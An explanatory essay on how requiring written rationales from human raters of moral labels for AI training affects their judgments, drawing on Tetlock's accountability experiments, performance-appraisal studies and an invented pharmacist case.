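# Requiring written justifications from raters: what accountability does to judgment and to moral labels

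## What does it mean to require a justification from a rater?

A rater (research papers also use "annotator" or "crowd worker") looks at an item, such as a sentence, a photograph or a chatbot's answer, and gives it a verdict or score, called a label. AI developers train models to reproduce these labels on new items and test existing models against them. A moral label answers a moral question, such as how wrong an act was.

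Some developers also ask raters to give reasons for a label, which are called its rationale. Collecting rationales takes time and money, and asking for them may change the label. A rater who knows she will have to defend a rating of 5 may think harder about it, or she may look for a rating that nobody will question.

In an invented case, a pharmacist gives medicine to a patient who cannot pay for it and hides the loss in the pharmacy's accounts. Raters score how wrong this was, from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong). Two raters both understand the story correctly, but one thinks of the patient and gives a 2, while the other thinks of the false entry and gives a 6.

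### Why developers ask for reasons

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe how developers usually combine raters' labels. Several raters label each item, and the developer takes the majority vote for yes-or-no questions and the average for scales. The result counts as the "ground truth". If five raters give the pharmacist 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, the dataset records 4.6. Nobody can tell from that number whether the raters disagreed about the missing medicine, the false entry or how far the patient's need excuses both.

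Rationales restore some of the information that a bare ranking leaves out. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project in which the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to read prompts on contested subjects, rank four possible answers to each, and explain their choices. In one part of the project, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. A model then judged whether the participants' written justifications supported each change, refuted it or had no bearing on it. Rankings alone would have been a poor basis for that check. OpenAI concedes that, even with the justifications, deriving a general rule from comments on single conversations is "not an exact science".

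The same participants rated criteria for a good answer and could also write their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria as a dataset in *CoVal*. They argue that the criteria are worth collecting because people who judge such answers weigh values against each other, such as caution and helpfulness, and a ranking shows which answer won but not which value mattered more.

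Developers also feed rationales to models directly. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of written explanations and found three uses for them: as extra data to improve a model's predictions, as examples that teach a model to explain itself, and as a reference for checking models' explanations.

### Writing reasons and being accountable

Accountability is the expectation that one will have to justify a judgment to someone else, called the audience. Giving raters a text box does not by itself create this expectation. In *An accountability account*, a review of research on accountability at work, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) explain that the person has an audience in mind, believes that it might ask for an explanation, and believes that rewards or penalties depend on its verdict. The evaluation itself need never happen. On this view, the person's state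 of mind drives their behaviour, whatever the formal arrangements are.

A rater can write a rationale without being accountable to anyone, or be accountable without writing one. Suppose one rater of the pharmacist's case types three sentences into a text box that, as far as she knows, no one will ever read. A colleague types nothing, but his supervisor has said that she may call on Friday to go over some of his scores.

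Labelling projects that ask for reasons often combine the effect of putting reasons into words with the effect of expecting someone to read them. If labels change after a developer adds a "please explain" field, either or both could be the cause.

Psychologists have mostly studied the effect of expecting a reader. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, for example, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues defined accountability as people's expectation that they would have to explain, justify and defend the grades they gave their own essays. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarises 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, an experiment with professional regulators, reports that 83% of the psychological research took place in the laboratory and 73% used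 student samples, mostly on unrealistic tasks. A student who makes one judgment for an experimenter she will meet in ten minutes is in a different position from a worker on a labelling platform who is on his two-hundredth item of the day.

### Five choices inside one requirement

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written for intelligence agencies, treat accountability as a set of variables: who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences. A developer who requires raters to justify their judgments sets at least five of these variables, perhaps without noticing. The variables do not all affect judgment in the same direction. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run many of the experiments on accountability, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve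 judgment, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical.

Justification requirements differ in who reads the reasons. The reader might be a supervisor, a fellow rater, a researcher, a language model or nobody. Tetlock and Mellers add that readers differ in status, how well they tolerate dissent and how strongly they react to failure. A supervisor who can cut off a rater's work is a different audience from a researcher who reads anonymized comments months later. OpenAI's participants wrote for a research team and, in effect, for a model, and the company's account doesn't mention anyone who would question them about what they wrote.

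It also matters what the rater knows about the reader's views. If the instructions say that a compliance officer will review all scores, a rater can guess that the officer dislikes false accounts, and can write a 6 and a sentence about honesty without thinking much about the case. If they say only that "a reviewer" will read the reasons, the rater has no such clue to the reader's views. Tetlock and Mellers note that an audience can change what people say they think or how they think, and one can't tell from the label alone which has happened.

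Timing is easy to get wrong because it covers both the order of the fields on the screen and the moment when the rater learns that she must explain herself. In a project on whether a text or a picture supports a given statement, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had raters choose a label, justify it in a short rationale, and then state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 6. But the raters were briefed on the procedure before they started, so they presumably knew while choosing a label that they would have to justify it. The accountability experiments are about this second kind of timing, which Hall and colleagues describe as whether people learn that they are accountable before or after they have committed themselves. By that test, nearly every rater is forewarned from the second item onwards, wherever the text box appears. A demand for justification would come truly late only if it were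 a surprise, for example if the developer collected a hundred scores and then asked the rater to defend twenty of them.

The reader also applies some standard. Under process accountability, a rater answers for how she reached her judgment, and under outcome accountability, she answers for whether it proved right. Events sometimes show whether an intelligence analyst's forecast was right, but no later event will show whether a rater was right to give the pharmacist a 5. In moral labelling, therefore, "being right" tends to become a matter of agreeing with the other raters or with a gold label (a reference answer, usually from experts), which stands in for the truth.

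Finally, justifications differ in form. Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish highlights, which mark words in the item itself, from free text and from structured explanations, which follow a set format. Highlights, also called extractive rationales, are quick to make and easy to compare, but they suit moral questions badly. A rater can mark "hides the loss in the pharmacy's accounts" but not the principle that deceiving an employer is wrong even in a good cause, because that principle appears nowhere in the story. Free text lets her state the principle, but it also lets raters write very little of substance. Before publishing their criteria, Hitzig and colleagues removed write-ins such as "Yes", "+1" and "I like this", along with contradictory ones such as "be neutral and take a position on one side".

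### What could make a moral label better?

When the true scores are known, researchers can check whether requiring a justification makes ratings more accurate. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, 247 students rated four fictional employees they had watched on video. The researchers had set each employee's true performance in advance by choosing the proportion of good and bad scenes. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing came closer to the true scores.

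Nobody can establish in advance how wrong the pharmacist's act truly is. Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons why an item may have no ground truth. The task may be so vague that raters answer different questions ("how illegal?" or "how blameworthy?"), or reasonable people may understand the question and still disagree. Better instructions can fix vagueness but can do little about honest disagreement. Researchers who study judgments with no knowable right answer therefore look for signs of a good process, and *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* lists the common ones as absence of bias, consistency, and having weighed all the information. For moral labels, five measures are available, all of them substitutes for a right answer that nobody can observe.

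**Agreement between raters** is the usual one. A standard statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. Two raters who agree on 80% of items when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of 0.6. Projects use such figures as a gate. For a dataset of comments on Bangladesh's July Uprising, *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) admitted only raters who reached 0.65, and paused and retrained anyone whose agreement later fell too low. That is sensible protection against careless work. On a moral question it also gives a rater with an unusual but serious view a reason to drop it. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a label far from the average is an outlier in the statistical sense only, and that the outlying rater may know more about the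 matter than the rest.

**Stability on retest** avoids this problem because it compares a rater's answers with her own earlier ones. If a rater gives the pharmacist a 3 today and a 6 two weeks later, with no new information, at least one of the scores reflects something other than the rater's settled view. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) questions whether methods for eliciting moral preferences can assume stable answers, and cites earlier evidence that people answer even a standard moral questionnaire somewhat differently the second time.

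Measuring **indifference to details that the raters themselves call irrelevant** requires an experiment. Suppose that one group reads that the pharmacist is warm and remembers every customer's name, another reads that she is curt, and the rest of the story is identical. To use made-up figures, the warm pharmacist might average 3.8 and the curt one 4.9. If the raters say, when asked, that her manner has no bearing on how wrong the act was, then the 1.1-point difference is an error by their own standards. The experiment could instead vary an outcome outside her control, such as whether the patient recovers or dies of an unrelated illness, or a stray fact, such as whether the pharmacy had just repainted its front. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* cites evidence that the tone or presentation of evidence can sway even professionals such as judges and auditors.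 The raters' own view of what is irrelevant is important to the test because philosophers still dispute whether luck in how things turn out can affect how much blame a person deserves. A rater who sincerely thinks it can has made no error when her score changes with the outcome.

**Agreement with considered or expert judgment** means comparing quick labels with slower ones, which could come from the same raters after they have had time, facts and a chance to hear objections, or from people with special knowledge. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "expert-driven" to "democratic" labelling and think different tasks belong at different points on it. The pharmacist's case belongs at two points. Pharmacists know better than most people whether falsified stock records endanger other patients, but they have no special authority on how heavily the deceit should count against the kindness.

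**Usefulness in training** asks whether a model does better for having the labels or the reasons. It is the most practical measure and the least tied to moral quality. When Hitzig and colleagues scored pairs of new answers by the participants' criteria, the rater preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The stated reasons therefore carried some information about preferences, though far from all of it. Reasons are not guaranteed to help on plainer tasks either. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) added human rationales to training data on cancer reports, keeping only those that passed a test of how well they supported the diagnosis by themselves. When training data was scarce, the results were inconsistent and got worse for some cancers.

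These measures can conflict. If the five raters who gave 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 learned that the reviewer thinks a 5 is about right, they might give 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 instead. The range would shrink from five points to two, agreement would rise, and the labels would be easier to predict, even if no one had thought any harder about the pharmacist. Shared prejudice has the same effect. If every rater marks the pharmacist down for being curt, a model that learns to do the same will match the labels better than one that ignores her manner.

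Relying on several measures at once isn't safe either. Raters who give every story a 4 agree completely, never change their answers on retest and ignore every irrelevant detail, but they also ignore every relevant one. A justification requirement could also make everyone a point harsher, and it would be hard to say whether that was better or worse. Tetlock and Mellers argue similarly that unless accountability improves forecasters' ability to tell one kind of case from another, it can only change which errors they make. A developer can test raters for that ability by adding versions of a story that differ in ways the raters do think matter, such as one in which a pharmacist hides the same medicine in order to sell it, and checking that the scores still differ.

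## How does the audience change what an accountable person thinks and says?

By the mid-1980s, experiments on accountability had produced seemingly contradictory results. Negotiators who had to answer to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, probably because they wanted to look tough. But in several of Tetlock's studies, people who expected to justify their judgments weighed the evidence more carefully and revised their first impressions more readily. In an experiment by Fox and Staw, decision makers with little job security and a sceptical board put the most resources into a policy that was already failing.

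According to Tetlock's social contingency model, proposed in 1985, people's response to accountability depends on whether they know the audience's views and whether they have already committed to a position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the whole model in a single experiment. They varied what people knew about the audience and whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after giving an opinion. A developer makes the same choice of order when placing a text box above or below a rating scale.

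### Three ways of coping

The model assumes that people are "cognitive misers", who like to make up their minds quickly, easily and with confidence. Accountability adds a social problem, because people risk disapproval if their audience finds a judgment unacceptable. They look for the easiest way to deal with this problem.

When accountable people know what their audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, the easiest thing to do is agree. Tetlock calls this the **acceptability heuristic**. A rater who gives the pharmacist a 6 because a compliance officer will read her reasons does not have to weigh the patient's need against the false entry, and she is unlikely to face an argument.

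If she knows nothing about the reader's views, she can't copy them. The reader might ask why she ignored the patient or why she excused a false record, so she has to think of both objections and decide how she would answer them. This is **preemptive self-criticism**, the one of the model's three strategies that a developer would want to encourage.

Now suppose she has already submitted a 3 when she starts to think about defending it. Moving to the reader's position would make her look as if she lacked conviction, and dwelling on objections would weaken her case. She therefore spends most of her effort finding reasons why 3 is right, which is called **defensive bolstering**.

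Tetlock and Boettger (1989) point out in *Accountability* that preemptive self-criticism also requires people to learn that they are accountable before they see the evidence. In Beck's interview, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock added that people must respect the audience and must not feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done. He calls the whole arrangement "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

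The model also allows for a mixture of these responses. Someone facing an unknown audience might think hard about objections while also drifting towards what she guesses the audience believes. A rating of 4 for the pharmacist could come from careful weighing or from a wish to avoid sharp disagreement with anyone, so researchers who test the model need to see some of the thinking as well as the rating.

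### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups of about 40. Everyone gave opinions on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on new nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. A quarter had no audience, and the experimenter promised them that nobody could trace their answers, which would go to researchers at another institution. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about their partner, while others heard that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

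In each of these conditions, half the participants wrote down their thoughts on the issues and then rated each policy on three 7-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). The other half did the rating first. All of them knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves. Most raters also know this from the start.

Two trained coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, a 1 to 7 measure of how many sides of an issue a writer recognises and how far the writer connects them. The score does not depend on which side the writer takes. One participant, who called capital punishment barbaric and could not see why anybody found this hard to understand, received a 1. Another, who was torn between crimes that seemed to deserve the death penalty and the danger of executing an innocent person, received a 3. To receive a 5, a participant had to relate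 the two sides, for example by explaining why victims and criminals see the matter differently and then supporting execution only when guilt was certain and the crime especially vicious.

The table gives the averages over the four issues. Attitudes run from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal).

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, attitudes first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, attitudes first |
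|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Participants who wrote their thoughts first, for a partner whose views they didn't know, had the most complex thoughts of any group, scoring 2.05 against 1.56 for those without an audience. The difference was statistically significant on three of the issues and in the same direction on tuition. Among participants who rated first, the same kind of partner lowered complexity, with scores of 1.39 against 1.64. Expecting such a partner therefore went with more two-sided thinking before people had taken a position and more one-sided thinking afterwards.

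Other measures point to bolstering. People who rated first listed more liberal thoughts than people who wrote their thoughts first (2.16 per issue against 1.72), and most of them already leaned liberal. Their thoughts also matched their ratings more closely. The correlation between liberal thoughts and liberal attitudes was 0.74 for people who rated first and 0.60 for people who wrote first.

Taking a position first did not simplify the thoughts of participants who had no audience. The thoughts they wrote were about equally complex in either order (1.56 and 1.64). The researchers had expected people to simplify their thoughts after taking a position, even if nobody was going to question them, in order to feel consistent. On this evidence, a rater who picks a label and then explains it to nobody has no particular reason to write a one-sided defence.

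### Why the missing shift was a surprise

Among people who wrote first, opinions moved towards those of the partner they expected, as the acceptability heuristic predicts. Those who expected a liberal averaged 5.49, which is 0.69 points more liberal than those with no audience, and those who expected a conservative averaged 4.37, which is 0.43 points more conservative.

The audience had no reliable effect on people who rated the policies straight away. All four of those groups fell between 4.50 and 4.71. If agreeing with the audience were an automatic way of saving effort, these people should have done it at least as readily as those who had time to think first.

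Tetlock and colleagues had described an alternative in advance. Someone preparing to talk to a conservative may try to imagine how a conservative sees the issue. Conservative arguments then come to mind more easily, and some may seem right. On this account, people need time to think before their opinions change.

Participants who wrote their thoughts first and expected a liberal partner listed 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 0.78 for those with no audience and 0.93 for those who expected a conservative. When the researchers controlled for these thoughts, the audience's effect on attitudes shrank but did not disappear. They concluded that the attitude shifts came largely from efforts to understand the partner's perspective. The remaining effect could come from simple accommodation or from thoughts that participants didn't write down.

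This makes the effect of a known audience harder to detect in a labelling project. A rater who copies the reviewer's view without believing it might write a thin rationale that reveals the copying. But a rater who has spent five minutes imagining the reviewer's arguments can write a full and sincere rationale for a score she would not have given if someone else were reviewing her work.

### Reasons before or after the label

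When people gave their opinion before writing their reasons, the audience had no apparent influence on the opinion, but the reasons were simpler and more one-sided. When they wrote down their thoughts first, those thoughts were more complex if they didn't know the audience's views, but their opinions shifted if they did.

A developer who can hide the reviewer's views from raters therefore has some reason to ask for the justification before the label. If those views can't be hidden, perhaps because the guidelines make the company's position obvious, there is some reason to ask for the label first and to read the justification as a defence of it. The raters in *In the Eye of the Beholder* chose a label before they justified it. If the 1989 results carry over, that order helped to keep the labels independent of the views of whoever would read the rationales, but made the rationales somewhat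 worse.

The experiment gives much less support to the idea that writing first improves the label itself. People whose partner had unknown views averaged 4.68 on the attitude measure, close to the 4.80 average for people with no audience. Averages can hide changes in individual opinions, and capital punishment has no correct answer to compare those opinions with. Still, a developer who puts the text box before the label should expect fuller reasons but not noticeably different scores.

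Fuller reasons don't necessarily lead to better judgment either. In another experiment published that year, Tetlock and Boettger found that accountable people also gave more weight to irrelevant details.

### How far the results carry over to raters

Even participants who expected a conversation were told that their written thoughts were confidential and that their partner would see only their ratings. They had little reason to show off in these notes, which makes the experiment better evidence about how they thought. But reviewers do read a rater's rationale. A rater who privately sees two sides of the pharmacist's case may leave one out if she expects the reviewer to treat mentioning both as a sign of confusion.

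The participants probably felt more committed to their answers than most raters do. Those with an audience signed their names after filling in the attitude scales. In the groups that rated first, they presumably signed before listing their thoughts, so they had already put their names to four political positions and knew that a stranger was about to question them. A rater who gives one story in a long batch a 3 commits to very little, especially if the platform lets her change it later, so she may bolster less.

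Raters, however, may feel more pressure to conform than the participants did, who expected one conversation with an equal who had no power over them. A reviewer who can reject a rater's work or drop her from the project gives her a much stronger reason to agree. A label given first may therefore not be as free of influence as the participants' attitudes were.

The sample leaned left, which affects the complexity scores as well as the attitudes. Participants listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and the conservative thoughts often qualified an otherwise liberal position. Such a qualification raises a text's complexity score by definition, so the coders were partly measuring the presence of a minority view in a mostly liberal group. The researchers also suspect that the political mood made people less willing to move towards a conservative partner.

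All the complexity scores were low. The best group averaged 2.05 on a scale that reaches 7, and no participant received a 7 on any issue. A text scores 1 if it presents only one side and 3 if it presents two without connecting them. Moving about a quarter of the texts from 1 to 3, with the rest unchanged, would produce the gain from 1.56 to 2.05. That gain would be useful in a dataset of rationales, but the raters as a group would still be far from carefully balancing competing principles.

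In the 1989 study, every participant who knew a partner's views also had to justify opinions to that partner. People might have moved just as far after merely hearing what another person thought, with no conversation to prepare for. Testing this requires a group that learns the audience's views without being accountable to it, which some of the studies of performance ratings included.

No published study appears to have repeated the full design, with its four audiences and two orders, so the findings about order rest on one experiment with about 40 people in each group. There is more evidence for the findings about the audience. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's 1985 paper, describes a 1983 experiment in which people who knew their audience's politics shifted their views towards them without thinking in more complex ways, while people who didn't know those politics kept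 their views and did think in more complex ways. But Tetlock ran that experiment too, and independent tests come mostly from research on how people rate each other at work.

### Accountable raters at work

Filling in an appraisal form is similar to labelling. A manager watches an employee's work, scores it and may have to defend the score to someone.

Mero and Motowidlo's *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, cited earlier as evidence that written justification can make ratings more accurate, also includes the comparison missing from the 1989 study. Some of the student raters heard that their subordinates' previous ratings had been too low. Among these raters, those who had to justify their ratings scored the subordinates more favourably than those who did not have to. Both groups had the same hint about what was wanted, so the difference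 must come from accountability.

A Virginia Tech thesis, *The social context of accountability*, found a similar effect. 191 women rated an interviewer's performance, and half of them were told that the supervisor had rated the interviewer poorly. Raters who were accountable and knew the supervisor's view gave lower scores than the other groups, and their general level of scoring was less accurate. The model also predicted that accountable raters who didn't know the supervisor's view would think in more complex ways and judge more accurately, but the thesis found neither effect.

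*Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), another thesis from the same university, complicates the first half as well. In that study, undergraduates expected to defend their ratings in a meeting with one of their own professors, a more realistic threat than a conversation with a stranger. Results from a control group for shifts towards a known view raised doubts about Tetlock's account of such shifts. So the evidence that accountability has an effect beyond that of knowing the audience's view is fairly good but not unanimous. The distinction may matter little to a developer, because a hint about the preferred answer can distort labels either way. If Mero and Motowidlo are right, asking for a justification makes the distortion worse.

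Managers also answer to the people they rate, whose views they usually know. *The effects of the leader–member exchange relationship on rater accountability* (2017), a review of this research, reports that raters who expect to face the ratee give higher scores, partly to avoid having to defend low ones. Raters who answer to their own supervisor give accurate scores if the supervisor prefers accuracy and generous scores if the supervisor prefers generosity. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students rated a fictional subordinate's clerical work. When the work was poor, students were more lenient if they expected to give the subordinate feedback or had seen the subordinate's self-rating, and they gave the highest ratings when both were true.

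Accountability does not always make raters generous. In *Obliterating rating distortions*, Ikramullah, Khalil and colleagues (2022) asked 110 undergraduates to rate a good and a poor performer on video, and compared their ratings with benchmark scores from ten senior managers. Accountable raters did not inflate the poor performer's ratings or mark down the good one's. This may be because people behave differently when they expect the reader to want accuracy. Doyle, in *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, distinguishes accountability that encourages a rater to appease someone from accountability for being accurate.

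Most of these studies used students, and the 2017 review points out that students in a simulation have never worked with the person they are rating. Real managers may have to work with that person for years. Paid raters of chatbot answers or moral stories are in some ways closer to the students, because they usually have no relationship with the people in the items, but they do have a continuing relationship with whoever checks their work.

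### People bring an audience with them

In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied professionals instead of students. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about 12 advertisements. They privately judged each advertisement, saw research data, and then predicted in numbers how much consumers would like it. Some expected to be accountable for their predictions and some did not. The research was sometimes a good guide to consumers' reactions and sometimes a poor one.

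When they were accountable, staff from the account and research departments relied more on the research data, and staff from the creative department relied on it less. Brown attributes this to "policy bolstering", in which each group falls back on the way of deciding that its own colleagues would approve of. Account and research staff have supervisors who like numbers and analysis, while people in creative departments value empathy and personal judgment.

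Accountable participants who received poor research gave more weight to their private judgment, so they had evidently considered the quality of the data rather than showing blind loyalty to a department. But accountability also made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. A project that gives extra weight to labels from confident raters could therefore weight some labels too heavily, since some of that confidence may come from the requirement to justify them.

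Brown's results also suggest that an "unknown" audience is harder to create than the model implies. A developer can decline to describe the reviewer, but raters may still imagine one, and accountability raises agreement only if they imagine roughly the same one. Suppose a former nurse and a former bookkeeper rate the pharmacist's case, knowing only that "a reviewer" will read their reasons. The nurse may prepare for a reader who cares about patients, and the bookkeeper for one who cares about records. Their scores could then differ more than if nobody had asked for reasons.

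### Guessing what the company wants

Most raters soon learn what their audience thinks. The worked examples in the guidelines show which answers the company considers right, and raters learn more from seeing which items reviewers accept or return. If the project removes people who agree too little with the other raters, they also have a reason to find out the majority's view. A rater who doesn't know her audience's views on her first morning may know them well by the end of the week, even though the instructions haven't changed.

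Suppose the rater gives the pharmacist a 3 and explains that the patient's need came first. The reviewer sends it back with the comment "please consider the falsified record". The comment may be fair, and a good reviewer might also have sent back a 6 that ignored the patient. But the rater learns that falsified records matter to this reviewer. When she reaches a story about a nurse who alters a chart to get a patient treated sooner, she starts thinking about the chart. If the 1989 experiment is a guide, that is enough to change her score, and she may feel that she has changed her mind.

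A rater may also guess wrongly what her audience wants. She might suppose that an AI company wants severe judgments because severity seems cautious, when the company has no such preference. The labels would then lean towards a view that nobody holds, and the reviewers might not notice, because each rationale would support its score.

Whether the new scores are her own depends partly on how long they last. In Beck's interview, Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt the audience's view and return to their old one when the audience has gone. The participants in 1989 gave their attitudes only once, so the experiment can't show how many would have gone back. A developer could test this with raters by giving them some of the same stories again later, with a credible promise that no reviewer will see the answers. If a rater's scores return to their old level, she probably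 changed them for the reviewer.

A developer could also borrow the 1989 design. If a project has two reviewers, one known to be strict about honesty and one known to put patients first, it can tell half of its raters that they will answer to the first and half that they will answer to the second, then give everyone the same stories. Any difference in average scores beyond chance is an effect of the audience. Also varying whether raters give the label or the written justification first would show whether giving the label first protects it from the audience's influence, as it seemed to in 1989.

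Some raters will resist the reviewer. In a review of the research that Beck quotes, Tetlock warned that people who think an audience has no legitimate claim to influence their beliefs may assert their own views more vigorously or disengage from the task. A rater who believes that a technology company has no business correcting her morals might defiantly change a carefully considered rating from 3 to 1. She might also paste the same sentence about patients' needs into every box.

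## Which biases does accountability reduce, and which does it increase?

A rater who doesn't know what the reviewer thinks tends to consider more sides of a question, but that is useful only if it leads to better judgments. Psychologists have tested whether it does by studying biases, which are errors that most people make in the same direction. To call a judgment biased, a researcher needs a standard it should meet. Nobody can prove which opinion on capital punishment is right, but a researcher can call a trial verdict biased if it depends on which side spoke first.

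Between 1983 and 1987, Tetlock reported that accountability reduced three biases. In 1989, he and Richard Boettger reported that it made a fourth worse. They suspected that accountability had both effects because it led people to take more information into account.

### Errors that people can catch by paying attention

When people read evidence piece by piece, the first part often influences how they interpret the rest, which psychologists call the primacy effect. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock had participants judge a defendant's guilt after reading evidence from a criminal case, with either the incriminating evidence or the defence evidence first. Participants who didn't have to justify their verdicts leaned towards the side they had read first. Tetlock and Boettger report that accountability removed this effect and improved people's memory of the evidence, but only for those who knew before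 reading that they would have to justify themselves. People who found out afterwards had presumably already let the earlier evidence affect how they interpreted the later evidence.

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* adapted this experiment to a more realistic case with incomplete and conflicting information. Accountable regulators took longer, recalled the facts more accurately and avoided recency bias, the opposite error of giving too much weight to the last information they saw. The benefit is not limited to students. The regulators also judged more accurately than a comparison group of students, so professional experience may help too.

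People also tend to explain others' behavior by their character and overlook the pressure they were under. Psychologists often test this with an essay whose author had no choice about which side to argue. Most readers still conclude that the author believes what the essay says. In Tetlock's 1985 version, which used essays about affirmative action, participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their impressions paid more attention to whether the author had a choice. Raters of the pharmacist's case could make the same mistake, for example by deciding that she is a dishonest person without asking what other ways her employer had left her to help the patient.

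Someone who claims to be 90% certain each time but is right only 70% of the time is overconfident. Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants some of a person's answers to a personality test and asked them to predict the rest. Accountable participants were right more often and were more realistic about how often they would be right. More complex thinking helped explain both improvements.

In Tetlock's three experiments, the participants already had what they needed to avoid the error and didn't have to learn a new method. The case file included the later evidence, the instructions made clear whether the essay's author had a choice, and the test answers contained inconsistencies that a careful reader could notice.

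### Whether the reader knows who wrote the reasons

Raters seldom grade their own work, but an experiment in which students graded theirs helps show which part of accountability matters. Most people think they are better than average at things they care about. Sedikides and colleagues reasoned that accountability could push such judgments either way, since people who must defend a grade might lower it to avoid seeming boastful or raise it to make a good impression.

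In one experiment, 77 students wrote a page on whether the United States should explore Mars, then graded their own work for qualities such as clarity and persuasiveness. Some expected to defend their grades in a ten-minute conversation with Chris Becker, described as a prize-winning doctoral student in logic and composition. These students gave themselves an average of 6.31 on a nine-step scale, compared with 6.82 for students whose grades were confidential. In a second experiment, which used an 11-step scale, the averages were 7.71 and 9.43. Accountability lowered the grades even when students were told that Becker was a high school student rather than an expert.

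The researchers compared the groups' grades with each other, not with an outside grader's. The lower grades therefore show that accountable students graded themselves less generously, but not necessarily more accurately.

Their third experiment, in which students graded themselves, comes closer to data labelling. One group expected to defend their grades to Becker under their own names. A second group had to justify their grades in writing, which Becker would scrutinise without learning who they were. A third group was not accountable at all. The average grades were 7.21, 7.94 and 8.27 respectively. The difference between the last two was well within the range of chance, so the anonymous writers graded themselves about as generously as the students who were not accountable. In a fourth experiment, people whom the reader could identify expected to be evaluated, and so paid more attention to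 their own weaknesses.

A worker who types anonymous reasons for a stranger to read later is in much the same position as the students in the anonymous writing group. Talking instead of writing could explain some of the difference between the groups, because the named students expected a conversation, as in the earlier experiments. The anonymous students also felt less accountable. Of those who answered a question about it, 28 of 49 thought they would have to justify their grades, compared with 40 of 45 named students. Adjusting for those answers did not remove the differences between the groups. If the finding holds for labelling, a project that hides its raters' identities from the reviewer may lose much of the effect of accountability, good or bad. But a worker number could be enough to make raters feel identifiable if rejected work and lost pay are tied to it.

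### When the extra facts are useless

In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found that people predicted good grades for a student who studied 31 hours a week and poor grades for one who studied 3 hours. When people also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved towards the average. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. The usual explanation is that people judge by resemblance. A student who hardly studies resembles their picture of someone with poor grades, and each detail outside that picture weakens the resemblance.

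Tetlock and Boettger expected accountable people to dilute their predictions even more, because they would try harder to use everything they were told. They gave 160 undergraduates a description of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours he studied. Others also learned irrelevant facts, such as that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Two further groups received facts that either supported or contradicted the first impression. When Robert was described as studying 31 hours, for example, a supporting fact was that he greatly enjoyed intellectual activities, and a contradictory one was that he found most of his courses boring.

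Half of the students knew in advance that they would have a taped interview about the kinds of information people use to form impressions. The rest heard that nobody, including the experimenter, would know their answers. Everyone spent five minutes thinking about Robert and writing down their thoughts, then predicted his grade point average. If they found what they had read useless, they were to predict 3.0, roughly the average at Berkeley.

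To make sure the irrelevant facts seemed irrelevant, the researchers used only facts that at least 80% of a separate group of students said had no value in predicting grades. Others confirmed that the facts were still uninformative when read together and did not suggest an average student.

In a second case, participants rated how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, was a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11 with 6 as the average. The relevant facts either pointed towards abuse (violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem) or away from it (a wish to adopt a second child and volunteer work at a school). The irrelevant ones included a skiing injury and an IQ of 110.

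The table shows how far the predictions were, on average, from 3.0 for Robert and from 6 for David. A larger number means a more extreme prediction in the direction of the relevant facts.

| Information | Robert, not accountable | Robert, accountable | David, not accountable | David, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Plus irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
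| Plus contradictory facts | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Plus supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

With irrelevant facts added, the accountable students' predictions about Robert lost most of their distance from the average:

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.11}{0.62} \approx 82\%$$

For unaccountable students, the loss was $(0.575 - 0.315)/0.575$, or about 45%. The losses in David's case were about 82% and 38%. Each average comes from only 20 people, but the difference in dilution between accountable and unaccountable students was statistically significant in both cases.

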